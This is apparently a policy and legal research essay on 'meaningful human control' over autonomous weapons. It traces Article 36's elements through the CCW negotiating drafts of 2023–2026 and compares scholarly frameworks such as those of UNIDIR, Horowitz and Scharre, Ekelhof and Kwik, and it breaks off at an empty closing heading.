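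The self-steering missile is a good example of useful automation, but it does not count against Article 36, because a person chose the target and Article 36's list does not require anyone to steer the weapon. The argument has to hold for a weapon that finds its own target, where the commander has stated only part of her intention. Suppose she wants to destroy the enemy's tanks in a valley. She would also want to spare a burnt-out tank that children are climbing on, but she does not know about it, so none of her instructions cover it. The weapon carries out only the part of her intention that someone turned into a target profile, an area and a time limit. It will also carry out an intention that she formed carelessly or from an old photograph. The value of serving the commander's intent therefore depends on the information and judgement behind it, and both are on Article 36's list.

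The American formula makes weapons easier to check in one respect. Pentagon policy uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that strikes people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Testers can count such strikes, but someone would have to define lapses of control before testers could count those. The acceptable number of unintended engagements depends on what "appropriate" means, which the Pentagon decides for its own weapons.

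Article 36 and the United States both want weapons that behave as their users expect, trained users, interfaces that people can understand, and a chain of command that is accountable for the attack. They disagree over Article 36's demand for a new human judgment before each attack. Under the American formula the level of judgment can vary, so one decision could cover a long series of strikes if someone in authority thinks that appropriate. The two also disagree over whether any of these requirements belong in a new treaty.

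### From guiding principles to limits on use

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that used the compromise term "human-machine interaction" and did not require meaningful human control or human judgment as such. Under the principles, this interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and it should ensure that people can use the weapon lawfully. Its quality and extent depend on the operational context and on the weapon as a whole. The term is weaker than either alternative, because an operator who simply approves every prompt is still interacting with the machine.

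The principles reflect accountability more fully than the other three elements. They keep human beings responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and they place the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They include nothing equivalent to the elements on accurate information or stopping an attack. The principles and Article 36 express the idea of accountability in parallel, since the ICRC had made the same point in 2017 and both took it from existing law.

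Groups of states then wrote competing proposals with more detail:

| Proposal | The human role | Uptake of Article 36's work |
|---|---|---|
| European group including France, Germany and the Netherlands, 2022 | A ban on weapons wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command; rules for the rest | Parallel idea |
| China, 2022 | A ban on weapons with a set of features, among them no human intervention and no way to end the attack | Parallel idea, for intervention |
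| Draft protocol by a mostly Latin American group, 2023 | Meaningful human control as a binding requirement | Shared wording |
| Draft articles by the United States, Britain, Japan and others, 2023 | Effects that people can anticipate and control as the law requires | Parallel idea, for predictability |

The Chinese test is the narrowest. If the ban applies only to weapons with every feature on the list, a manufacturer can avoid the ban by fitting an off switch, even if nobody is able to use it.

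The Group's report of May 2023, which combined elements of several approaches, called on states, where necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and to train operators. In 2015 Article 36 had named target profiles, time and area as factors that affect control, but the 2023 list is much closer to the ICRC's 2021 rules, which also included scale. In the report, states put such limits into a text of their own, though the words "where necessary" left each government to decide when to apply them.

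### The rolling text up to December 2025

Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, gave delegates a single draft to work on. The draft is divided into "boxes" on different parts of a possible instrument (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). Its central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the American term "judgement" with Article 36's "control" and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which is much closer to the American "appropriate".

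Delegates did not agree on what the phrase required. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the version of 8 November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without such judgement and control. The next year the Chair sent delegations questions about the phrase, which are reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He asked whether it acknowledges that people may sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. He also asked which factors should decide "the necessary amount and timing", and an answer would have set a threshold, or at least begun to set one.

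The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 contained no answer and no longer included the prohibition. Under this draft, judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The Chair also moved the requirement out of the box on existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he did so because the new box covers obligations specific to these weapons. The move helps governments that want new rules, because it treats the requirement as more than a restatement of existing law. It also gives governments that oppose new rules a ground for rejecting the requirement.

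Most of the draft's detail was in the measures that states "should" take:

| Clause of December 2025 | Nearest element | What someone could measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects | Technology (predictability) and information | How far forecasts match results | "Adequately" |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | None directly; they support information | Minutes, square kilometres, strikes | No figures |
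| A human assesses the legal obligations | Judgement | Whether a record of the assessment exists | None |
| The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human | Judgement, and predictability | Whether the software allows it | "Significantly" |
| Someone can switch the weapon off in time, and/or it destroys or disables itself | Intervention | Time from command to stop | "Timely" |
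| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | None directly | Whether the weapon stays inside | None |
| Testing, instructions and training | Technology (transparency) and information | Whether tests and courses took place | None |
| A responsible chain of command; investigation of incidents | Accountability | Named people, completed inquiries | None |

Every element has some counterpart here, but the "and/or" in the clause on switching off removes much of the demand for intervention. A munition that nobody can recall satisfies the clause if it destroys itself when its fuel runs out. Roff and Moyes had allowed something similar in 2016 by letting a system or process intervene, which could be as simple as a timer.

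The clause on the number of engagements departs further from Article 36. A limit of five, for example, would allow five strikes after a single human decision. Article 36 wanted a clear answer on whether such strikes are one attack or five, and the draft does not require a new judgement at each attack. In 2013, Alistair Burt told Parliament that setting the parameters is the human element. The draft's definition partly addresses this, because a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Whether setting them is enough control depends on the context.

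A commander might fire a salvo of munitions that searches 25 square kilometres of farmland for tanks for an hour, with an expected four false matches. She has fixed the area and the time, the target profile describes military objects, and the munitions destroy themselves at the end. She has also anticipated the false matches, in the sense that she expects them. To stop her, a reviewer would have to argue that she has not limited the effects as the law requires. Under the draft, that argument depends on the same rules of distinction and precaution whose application to these weapons is in dispute.

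The draft omits two parts of Article 36's list. It does not require the weapon to be reliable or the commander to define the outcome she wants. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the deleted clause on traceability had also required effects to be adequately predictable, reliable and explainable to those responsible. The American influence is easy to see in the December draft, which calls for understandable interfaces, guidance and training to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", the Pentagon's term.

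### What the draft of July 2026 restored

The Group discussed the text again in March, and UNODA lists a new version dated 5 June and a draft final report dated 7 July. The July draft reflected Article 36's first element more fully than the other versions. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft's requirement that a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions be adequately predictable and reliable, with tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". The draft also called for traceability and explainability.

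This is close to Article 36's November 2017 questions for weapon reviewers. Beyond individual words, both texts limit the test to the same three functions and specify realistic conditions. The overlap counts as shared wording but does not establish borrowing, because by 2026 the Group's own definition of the weapons was "identify, select and engage", and the ICRC had been pairing predictability with reliability for a decade.

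The ICRC asked states to keep the text as a baseline, but it wanted to add two of its 2021 proposals. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which the July draft no longer contained, would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. To show why this limit was needed, the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

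Human Rights Watch also urged delegates on 1 September to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. It singled out the limits on targets, time, space and number of engagements, and the assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. It also made a smaller request that turned out to be important, to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

### The cuts of September 2026

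The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the Thursday morning, the Chair circulated a revised draft and explained his changes. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the UN's automatic transcript, records his explanation. He had removed a paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, while others feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He said the limits on use followed the language of the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational.

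The Chair had also weakened the requirement that people understand these weapons. Since understanding is "difficult to ensure", the draft now required only that they *can* be understood. An army could meet this standard by having a good manual, even if its operators had never read it. Article 36's definition of transparency has the same weakness, but Article 36 separately requires the user to have the information. The Chair knew that some delegations also objected to terms in a nearby paragraph, saying they were not agreed terms in the law of war and had no shared interpretation. He kept the terms, with explanations, because many other delegations valued them.

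Most delegations that spoke were ready to accept this version. Switzerland called it a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against further dilution. The United States said its remaining concern was that the text should state existing law correctly and clearly mark whatever was not law. It pointed out that states are party to different treaties. This is a real difficulty for a country outside Additional Protocol I, and a lawyer can raise it without wanting to weaken controls. But the drafters could have addressed it without deleting predictability and reliability, by keeping them as recommended practice, which is how the December draft treated nearly all its measures.

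The Group agreed its final report late on the Friday night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed, as were those to design and development, ethical considerations, and all international law other than the law of war. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the same two governments forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence. Austria said "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

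The requirement about reviewing targets has no clear equivalent in the December draft. The nearest clause requires only that a human assess the legal obligations, with attention to the effects of the weapon's selection of targets. In any case, a duty to approve each target would have been odd in a text about weapons defined as engaging targets without an operator's intervention.

Delegates described what survived when they met again the following week to prepare the Review Conference. The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, supplies most of the final column here:

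| Element | Draft of July 2026 | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Adequately predictable and reliable functions; explainability; realistic tests | These properties removed; technical characteristics of tests left for later |
| Information | People understand capabilities and effects | The weapons' use and anticipated effects can be understood |
| Judgement and intervention | Human judgement and control, with four practical measures | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly, with some measures |
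| Accountability | Responsibility, investigation, traceability | Responsibility kept; traceability removed; practical implementation left for later |

States preserved the judgment element better than the technological one, but in a looser form. Italy told the meeting that judgment and control may be exercised "directly or indirectly", which answers the Chair's 2025 question in favour of the governments that wanted latitude. A person who sets a target profile in the morning may be exercising indirect control over a strike that afternoon. France listed further gaps, including the absence of limits on a weapon's ability to modify its own mission parameters. Moyes had already rejected weapons that rewrite their own target profiles, and this was one of the few points on which a simple yes-or-no rule was possible. Panama regretted the absence of some of the operational guidance on how to apply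 judgment and control in practice.

The order of the nouns also changed. In "human judgement and control", "human" can describe both nouns. In "control and human judgment", it describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that a technical system may supply the control. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text clarifies that humans exercise the control. The United States praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. It had thus accepted the word "control" in a consensus text, and in exchange the text required very little that an outsider could test.

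Russia explained its reasons more openly, telling the preparatory meeting that human control is an important means of ensuring compliance with the law but that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and expected the weapons to help compliance with the law. If each state chooses the form of control, Russia and Article 36 can both endorse human control without agreeing on anything a weapon must do. Austria saw this danger and warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

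### The Review Conference and the General Assembly

The November outcome followed the same pattern. Before the final session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch reported 76 states by the end of the session, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. That is a majority of about 55%, but the CCW does not decide by vote. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* names the seven states that formally proposed to begin negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

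Russia held up the opening day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026). The ICRC wanted binding rules within one year. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Israel joined Russia and the United States in opposing binding commitments, while nearly 100 states supported them. In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed to take two years to "elaborate" an instrument.

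The Group may recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to A News, and insisted that the path to a treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit. The mandate has moved from formulating elements "of an instrument" to drafting the instrument itself, but any party can still block its content, as happened in September.

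In October the General Assembly's First Committee in New York, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. No state has a veto there, and supporting a resolution commits a government to much less than accepting a treaty clause, so the figure is better evidence of support for talks than for any particular form of control. It also doesn't mean that 163 states want the talks to leave Geneva. South Africa, which favours a clear negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the work outside the CCW, and South Korea and India warned against fragmentation. They want the major military powers to take part. Supporters of another forum can answer that those powers had just removed predictability and reliability from the text.

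### Who would do the checking

None of these texts, from the guiding principles to the drafts of 2026, names an assessor outside the government that owns the weapon. The December draft relied on each state's own legal reviews, tests and internal investigation mechanisms, and it encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The proposals for the next two years mostly keep this approach. The United States wants voluntary exchanges on how states implement their obligations, and subgroups for particular legal and technical issues. India suggested a mandate for states to discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home.

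Such exchanges could still be useful if they dealt with specific cases. According to UNODA's programme, UNIDIR ran four workshops during the September session in which delegates worked through legal questions about realistic uses of autonomous weapons. An organiser could give ten defence ministries the same scenario and ask each for the longest search time, the largest area and the highest number of expected false matches it would allow. Widely varying answers, such as search times from five minutes to six hours for the same stretch of farmland, would show delegates how little the term "context-appropriate" had settled. If most answers fell within a narrow range, the Group could put a figure in a draft.

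## How scholars revised the list and tried to make it a working test

While diplomats negotiated the wording, researchers tried to work out what human control would require of an officer who launches a weapon or an official who reviews one. Some of this research came out before Article 36's four elements and may have influenced them.

### Control over what?

Moyes and the ICRC's Neil Davison took part in a UNIDIR meeting on meaningful human control in May 2014. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), which drew on that meeting, warned that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the end of Article 36's phrase.

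Because of this omission, two governments can both promise meaningful human control and mean quite different things. A crew that leaves a missile-defence gun on for a day controls the weapon system, but it controls each attack only if the day's firing counts as a single attack.

UNIDIR listed eight parameters that affect control: the weapon's function and how well its users understand it, limits on space, limits on time, predictability, whether the targets are people or objects, whether the weapon moves, how reliably it complies with the law, and verification. It raised doubts about nearly all of them, and some of these doubts apply to the limits on use that states were still drafting in 2026. A time limit achieves little if the weapon restarts each time the limit expires. A rule would also have to specify who may restart it and what that person must check first. It is hard to verify that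 a weapon out of radio contact has stopped. Limits on place are hard to keep because armies often use weapons in settings they weren't designed for.

The institute also distinguished the predictability of a weapon's actions from that of their results, much as Moyes did two years later.

UNIDIR also considered two narrower ideas. States could ask only how predictably a weapon complies with the law, or only whether a human intended each killing. Testers can in theory measure predictability before a weapon is used, but test conditions may not match real ones. Requiring intent doesn't settle whose intention counts, since a programmer and a commander may have intended different things. UNIDIR thought the broader idea of human control covered both.

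### Three components drawn from weapons in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, took a more practical approach. Writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they examined what advocates had demanded and how armed forces already use weapons. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

- people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
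- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful;
- developers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and its operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything she knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer steers the missile. They still consider her in control because, unlike the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, she judges whether to fire, using that information and what she knows about the weapon and the situation.

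Horowitz and Scharre argued that no definition will succeed if it rules out weapons that armed forces use without controversy. This was their main objection to the demands made in May 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that supports a ban. ICRAC had called for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, active thought with enough time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

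The reply succeeds against ICRAC's wording, but it has a drawback. Horowitz and Scharre drew their components from existing practice, so it was almost inevitable that all their examples of existing practice would satisfy them. The components can distinguish the fighter pilot from the person watching the light, but they are much less useful for assessing whether a weapon already in service has too little human control, the question Article 36 raised about sensor-fused weapons.

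### Which way the influence ran

Article 36 clearly influenced Horowitz and Scharre. They reproduced its three requirements from April 2013, credited it with the phrase "meaningful human control", and preferred its demand for "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness. On the scale of uptake, this is explicit citation of both the list and the phrase.

There is weaker evidence that Horowitz and Scharre influenced Article 36 in turn. In 2016 Article 36 added an element on technology to its 2013 list, and Horowitz and Scharre had in the meantime made design and testing a component. Their wording on information about "the target, the weapon, and the context" also resembles the 2016 list, which covers the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. But UNIDIR had named predictability and knowledge of the weapon a year before them, after a meeting that Moyes attended, and Article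 36's own memorandum of May 2014 already asked commanders to predict a weapon's effects. Moyes could have taken the idea from any of these or developed it himself, so the resemblance is best treated as a parallel idea.

Horowitz and Scharre thought that a requirement to abort or redirect a weapon after launch lacked "feasibility and precedent in warfare", but Article 36's 2016 list includes a potential for timely intervention. This is closer to ICRAC's demand, though Moyes softened it for weapons that operate only briefly.

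### How much content existing law can supply

In 2016, Crootof compared the lists of ICRAC, Horowitz and Scharre, Article 36 and the ICRC. She thought breaking control into factors was productive but did not remove the vagueness, because governments that stopped arguing about "meaningful" would argue about "sufficient information" or "proper training" instead.

Crootof saw advantages in this vagueness. States can agree that everyone has a right to life before they settle what it implies for capital punishment. The law of war already contains two vague prohibitions, on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on those that cause unnecessary suffering. These settle extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. Crootof gives the example of anti-personnel mines, which campaigners said the law already forbade as indiscriminate, while the United States replied that self-destructing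 and self-deactivating mines were not inherently unlawful.

The example also shows the limits of vague rules. The general prohibition did not settle the argument over mines, and the states that wanted to eliminate them wrote a specific ban in 1997. A vague requirement of human control might likewise start a useful argument that states could settle only with a more precise rule.

Crootof proposed using the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as an "interpretive floor", so that no one may interpret the requirement for human control in a way that weakens them. Suppose a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. A strict requirement for awareness and a means of calling off the attack might favour the bomber, even if the munition is more accurate and would kill fewer people. Crootof would reject any definition that puts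 control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

Article 36's list does not require the commander to choose the bomber, since a person has picked the target in both cases and the list does not require continuous steering. Her floor undermines the list more where it protects soldiers. Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack mainly protect civilians. If risk to troops also counts, a government could reject almost any pause for human judgement by arguing that it exposes a crew for a few more seconds. In any case, a reviewer could use the floor only to exclude bad definitions, not to decide how much information or time is enough.

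The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* raises a related objection, that an element requiring information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects adds no value because the law of war already requires it. The law does impose this duty, but it does not specify how much a commander must know. Article 36 answered a similar Dutch argument in its November 2017 paper by saying that even an implicit principle should be made explicit if autonomy threatens to erode the legal terms it depends on. That is a fair reason to restate the duty, but a restatement that still does not specify how much the commander must know gives her little more guidance than the law does.

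### A pilot who never sees the target

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post by the researcher Merel Ekelhof, makes a different criticism, that the debate concentrated too much on the operator. Ekelhof had interviewed or talked with more than 50 people who work on military targeting. She illustrated her point with a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

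Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the points to aim at and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, before take-off or in flight, and flies to where the bomb can reach them. The aircraft's sensors are of little use in this weather, so the pilot typically does not confirm the target by sight. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. The damage report may also need later checks, because the pilot can see so little.

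A pilot who presses a switch at a computer's suggestion sounds much like Article 36's example of a person who is not in control. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) accepts that one can argue either way about whether the pilot is in control, since the pilot may know from the briefing what the bomb will hit and what it will do. She thinks it is more useful to ask whether the armed forces as an organisation control the critical decisions. She sees control as "distributed" among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and choose weapons, often before anyone has decided which weapon to use. She concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

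This objection is stronger against the fire-button premise than against the list of elements. Article 36 accepted in 2016 that information may come from a wider system, and its accountability element extends to the people who supply it. Heather Roff, in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, says that Moyes's earliest arguments never required physical control of a weapon, and that human control includes the processes and doctrines that uphold it. Horowitz and Scharre had also described a pilot who strikes a target that others selected. They accept that people may rely on each other's decisions, provided that this does not become "blind trust" and that each person remains responsible for their own part.

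The F-16 mission does fairly well on Article 36's list when the list is applied to the whole organisation. People understand the bomb, somebody has studied the compound, and a commander has judged the attack with legal advice. The weak point is the time between that judgement and the release. If a family takes shelter in the compound at dusk, after the lawyers have finished their work, the pilot cannot see them through the cloud. Spreading control over many people makes it easy for each of them to assume that someone else will make the final check. An army that relies on distributed control should therefore name the person who must make that check and limit how old that person's information may be.

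The example also differs from an autonomous weapon in that somebody chose that compound, and the bomb flies only to its coordinates. When a munition searches a valley for tanks, nobody in the chain has picked the particular vehicle it will strike. Adding more staff officers before launch may improve the choice of valley, but they still don't choose the vehicle.

### When the machine proposes the targets

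Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, combined the conditions of Roff and Moyes with those of Horowitz and Scharre. The combined list requires an informed and trained operator, a predictable, transparent and well-tested system, and time to intervene. Schwarz doubts that an operator can meet such conditions once artificial intelligence takes over much of the target-finding.

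Roff and Moyes treat a weapon as a tool that carries out its user's intention. Schwarz rejects this view for complex AI systems, because such a system also shapes what its users see, which options they consider and how fast they have to choose. She finds tensions between human control and these systems in how people think, what they can know and how much time they have.

One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a United States Army programme for ground vehicles that was meant to help crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. The software searches the sensor data and lists "objects of interest". Because a person then chooses the target from the list, this use falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the problem she describes is still recognisable. A gunner can reject every item on the list but is unlikely to think about a vehicle the software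 has left off, or to notice the farmyard around a vehicle it has marked with a box.

Experiments could partly settle how far this defeats human control. Testers could plant civilian vehicles among the suggestions. If trained crews rejected nearly all of these vehicles, it would be hard to maintain that the crews exercised no control. If they approved most of them, Schwarz would have good evidence. Her argument is harder to test where it concerns moral judgement rather than mistakes. A crew that has learned to see a street as a series of boxes might sort the boxes accurately without asking whether to attack the street at all. Someone would have to ask that before the display comes on, and a test of individual prompts would not show whether anyone had.

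Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, starts instead from the machine's limits, arguing that systems have only "bounded autonomy", much as humans have only bounded rationality. This is a useful correction to talk of machines that decide everything, but it brings back the dispute Article 36 had with the British government in 2013. Every weapon works within some limits, so limits alone cannot show that people control it, and someone still has to decide how tight those limits must be.

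### Weapon review as a test

Article 36's most direct attempt to make the elements usable was its November 2017 paper. States in Geneva had been treating a new duty to keep weapons under human control as a rival to better reviews under existing law. Article 36 combined the two. The new duty would give reviewers a reason to examine human control, and they would then assess whether each weapon allowed enough of it.

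Article 36 repeated Moyes's argument that reviews under existing law cannot stop autonomy from stretching the meaning of "attack" and concluded that stronger reviews could not replace a new obligation. Without that obligation, it wrote, there would be "no specific basis" for requiring reviewers to ask its questions. That is true of an international requirement, but a willing ministry could still adopt the questions by itself.

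The paper lists questions under each of the four elements for reviewers to ask at different stages of development and about particular uses. The questions cover the procedures and command structure around the machine as well as the machine itself. The same munition could therefore pass in an army that limits its search area and fail in one that does not. This makes sense for a test of control, but a certificate would have to name the permitted uses as well as the weapon to mean much.

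The questions also interact. Article 36's example is a weapon with a broad target profile, which may need a smaller area and a shorter time of operation than one with a narrow profile. The formula for false matches shows how such a trade could work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer allows at most 0.1 expected false matches per attack, in a district with 2 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and 0.1 new arrivals per square kilometre each minute. The largest permitted areas are then:

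| Share of civilian vehicles that fit the profile | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 km² | 4 km² | 2.5 km² |
| 2% | 2 km² | 1 km² | 0.63 km² |
| 4% | 1 km² | 0.5 km² | 0.31 km² |

If the share doubles, halving the area always compensates, but shortening the time may not. At a share of 4%, the vehicles already present in 2 square kilometres produce 0.16 expected false matches, so even an instant search would exceed the limit of 0.1. A reviewer could calculate all this before the war and give commanders the table. But the whole table depends on that limit, and Article 36 doesn't supply one.

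The paper calls its framework preliminary and says that it does not "indicate clear lines" between sufficient and insufficient control. It allows for a rule that certain technologies never permit enough control, whatever the procedures around them, but it names no such technologies. Because the framework is open, the same questions can be applied to a mine, a ship's gun or a weapon nobody has built yet. But two careful reviewers can also answer every question in the same way and still reach opposite verdicts.

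States could measure how serious this problem is by having two ministries apply the questions to the same 20 weapons and uses. Suppose each ministry approves 16. If they chose those 16 at random, they would still agree on about 68% of the cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on 14 of the 20, or 70%, would therefore be almost worthless as evidence that the questions guide anyone's judgement, but agreement on 18 would be impressive. Article 36 reports no trial of any kind.

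### Boardman and Butcher's definition

In 2019 Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, wrote a paper on human control of AI for a NATO workshop. They looked at military AI in general, not only weapons. Schwarz quotes their account of control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that influence AI systems and "enable the best possible operational outcome".

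Article 36's list also includes timely and informed choices, but their purpose is to let people judge whether an attack is lawful and acceptable. An operational outcome might be the destruction of a depot, and a commander could achieve the best available outcome with little thought for damage to the shop next door. Boardman and Butcher listed compliance with ethical and legal obligations among the reasons for human control, so they presumably did not mean that commanders should pursue an outcome regardless of those obligations. But a ministry that copied only their definition could easily read it that way.

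Boardman and Butcher's treatment of intervention is more useful. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, quotes them as asking for an ability to affect a system "in time to prevent an undesirable act". This gives "timely" a limit that testers can use, because the command must take effect before the harm. Roff and Moyes had allowed anything from picoseconds to days. Testers could run the same scenarios with and without an operator at the controls. They would have to count both the mistaken strikes she prevents and the proper strikes she stops. Boardman and Butcher also connect control with training, which lets users learn how a system behaves in different situations, and with transparency, which engineers have to build in long before a commander receives the weapon.

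### Kwik's sequence of decisions

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, thought the debate had produced too many separate lists. He compared Article 36's elements with the ICRC's similar 2016 list and found that even these two were hard to merge item by item. So he looked for common themes in statements, reports and academic papers from 2013 to 2021, giving each statement equal weight regardless of who made it.

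He started from a 2020 report by Amanda Musco Eklund for the Swedish defence research agency. Eklund had found six recurring elements: control of the context, understanding of the system, understanding of the environment, predictability and reliability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability. Kwik regrouped them into five "facets" and linked them in the order in which a commander would meet them:

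1. *Awareness.* She learns how the weapon works, what the surroundings are like and how the two will affect each other.
2. *Weaponeering.* She decides whether to use this weapon at all.
3. *Context control.* She limits its targets, area and time, clears civilians away if she can, and may keep a link to an operator.
4. *Predictability.* What she knows and the limits she has set let her foresee the results.
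5. *Accountability.* Her knowledge and decisions allow others to hold her responsible.

After the attack she assesses what happened, and the sequence starts again.

Kwik's framework improves on Article 36's list mainly through the order of its steps. If a commander does not know how a munition's classifier treats tractors, the framework gives her three options before launch: find out, choose another weapon, or restrict this one to a place without tractors. The framework also treats predictability as the result of other steps, which explains why predictability is so hard to certify for a weapon on its own.

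Kwik also moves responsibility from the designer to the commander. Article 36 asks for reliable and transparent technology. In Kwik's framework, reliability and transparency matter mostly because the commander needs to know about them, and the commander's remedy for a bad weapon is to refuse it. A commander in a well-stocked army may be able to do that, but a unit that is under attack and has only one kind of munition will probably use it. Kwik accepts that design and procurement matter, but he limits the framework to the operational phase.

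He also quotes Jeroen van den Boogaard and Mark Roorda, who think that a "full capacity to decide" on a weapon's use may fully compensate for not understanding its effects. That capacity compensates only if the commander decides against using the weapon. If she launches it, her freedom to refuse has not protected anyone, because she still does not know what the weapon will do.

Kwik found that, for most items, sources that left one out did not object to it. They openly disagreed about one item, a live link that lets a person supervise and intervene. Some called it essential, and others denied that the law requires it. Kwik read Article 36's 2017 paper as leaving the question open. He kept the link in the merged framework and marked it as disputed, which is accurate but does not tell a reviewer whether the link is required.

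Kwik's method may also overstate how much agreement there was on the rest. The sources he counted include Article 36, Roff and Moyes, the ICRC, UNIDIR, and Horowitz and Scharre. Several of these authors had read one another or attended the same meetings, so their similar lists are not independent opinions, and even real agreement would show only that the elements are popular.

Kwik's claim about accountability is more doubtful. He says that if the commander has carried out the earlier steps properly, accountability "follows naturally", because awareness and prediction supply the mental element and her choices supply the causal one. This reasoning holds for a commander who recklessly sends a weapon to the wrong place and then pleads ignorance. But if a careful commander's munition strikes a farmer's lorry that nobody could have expected, the framework only helps investigators identify her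 as the person who made the decision. She did not intend to hit the lorry, so the mental element is missing.

### What each version keeps

The versions differ most in how they treat technology and intervention:

| Version | Technology | Information | Judgement and intervention | Accountability | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR, 2014 | Predictability | Knowledge of weapon and context | No separate parameter | Part of verification | Limits on space and time; type of target; mobility; standard of compliance |
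| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Design and testing | Kept | Conscious decision; no duty to be able to abort | A result of control | Training |
| Article 36, 2017 | Kept, as questions | Kept, as questions | Questions on intervention only | Kept, as questions | Weapon review as the method |
| Boardman and Butcher, 2019 | Transparency as support | "Informed" choices | "Timely" choices; intervention before the harm | Not in the definition | Operational outcome; training |
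| Eklund, 2020 | Predictability and reliability | Split into system and environment | Supervision and intervention; judgement dropped | Kept | Control of the context |
| Kwik, 2022 | Predictability as a result; the rest as things to know | Split into weapon, context and interaction | Choice of weapon; intervention disputed | A result of the other steps | Context control; assessment after the attack |

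UNIDIR and Horowitz and Scharre published before Article 36's list existed, so their entries show only overlap with it. Among the later versions, the most common addition is direct control over the context, such as limits on area and time. Article 36 had treated these limits mainly as aids to a commander's knowledge. Eklund and Kwik, like the ICRC before them, treated them as a form of control in their own right. A commander can impose such limits even when she understands the weapon poorly.

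Some scholars took other approaches instead of revising the list. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start by asking whether a system tracks human reasons and whether one can trace its results to a responsible person. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini require different levels of control for different weapons and uses.

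### Trials so far

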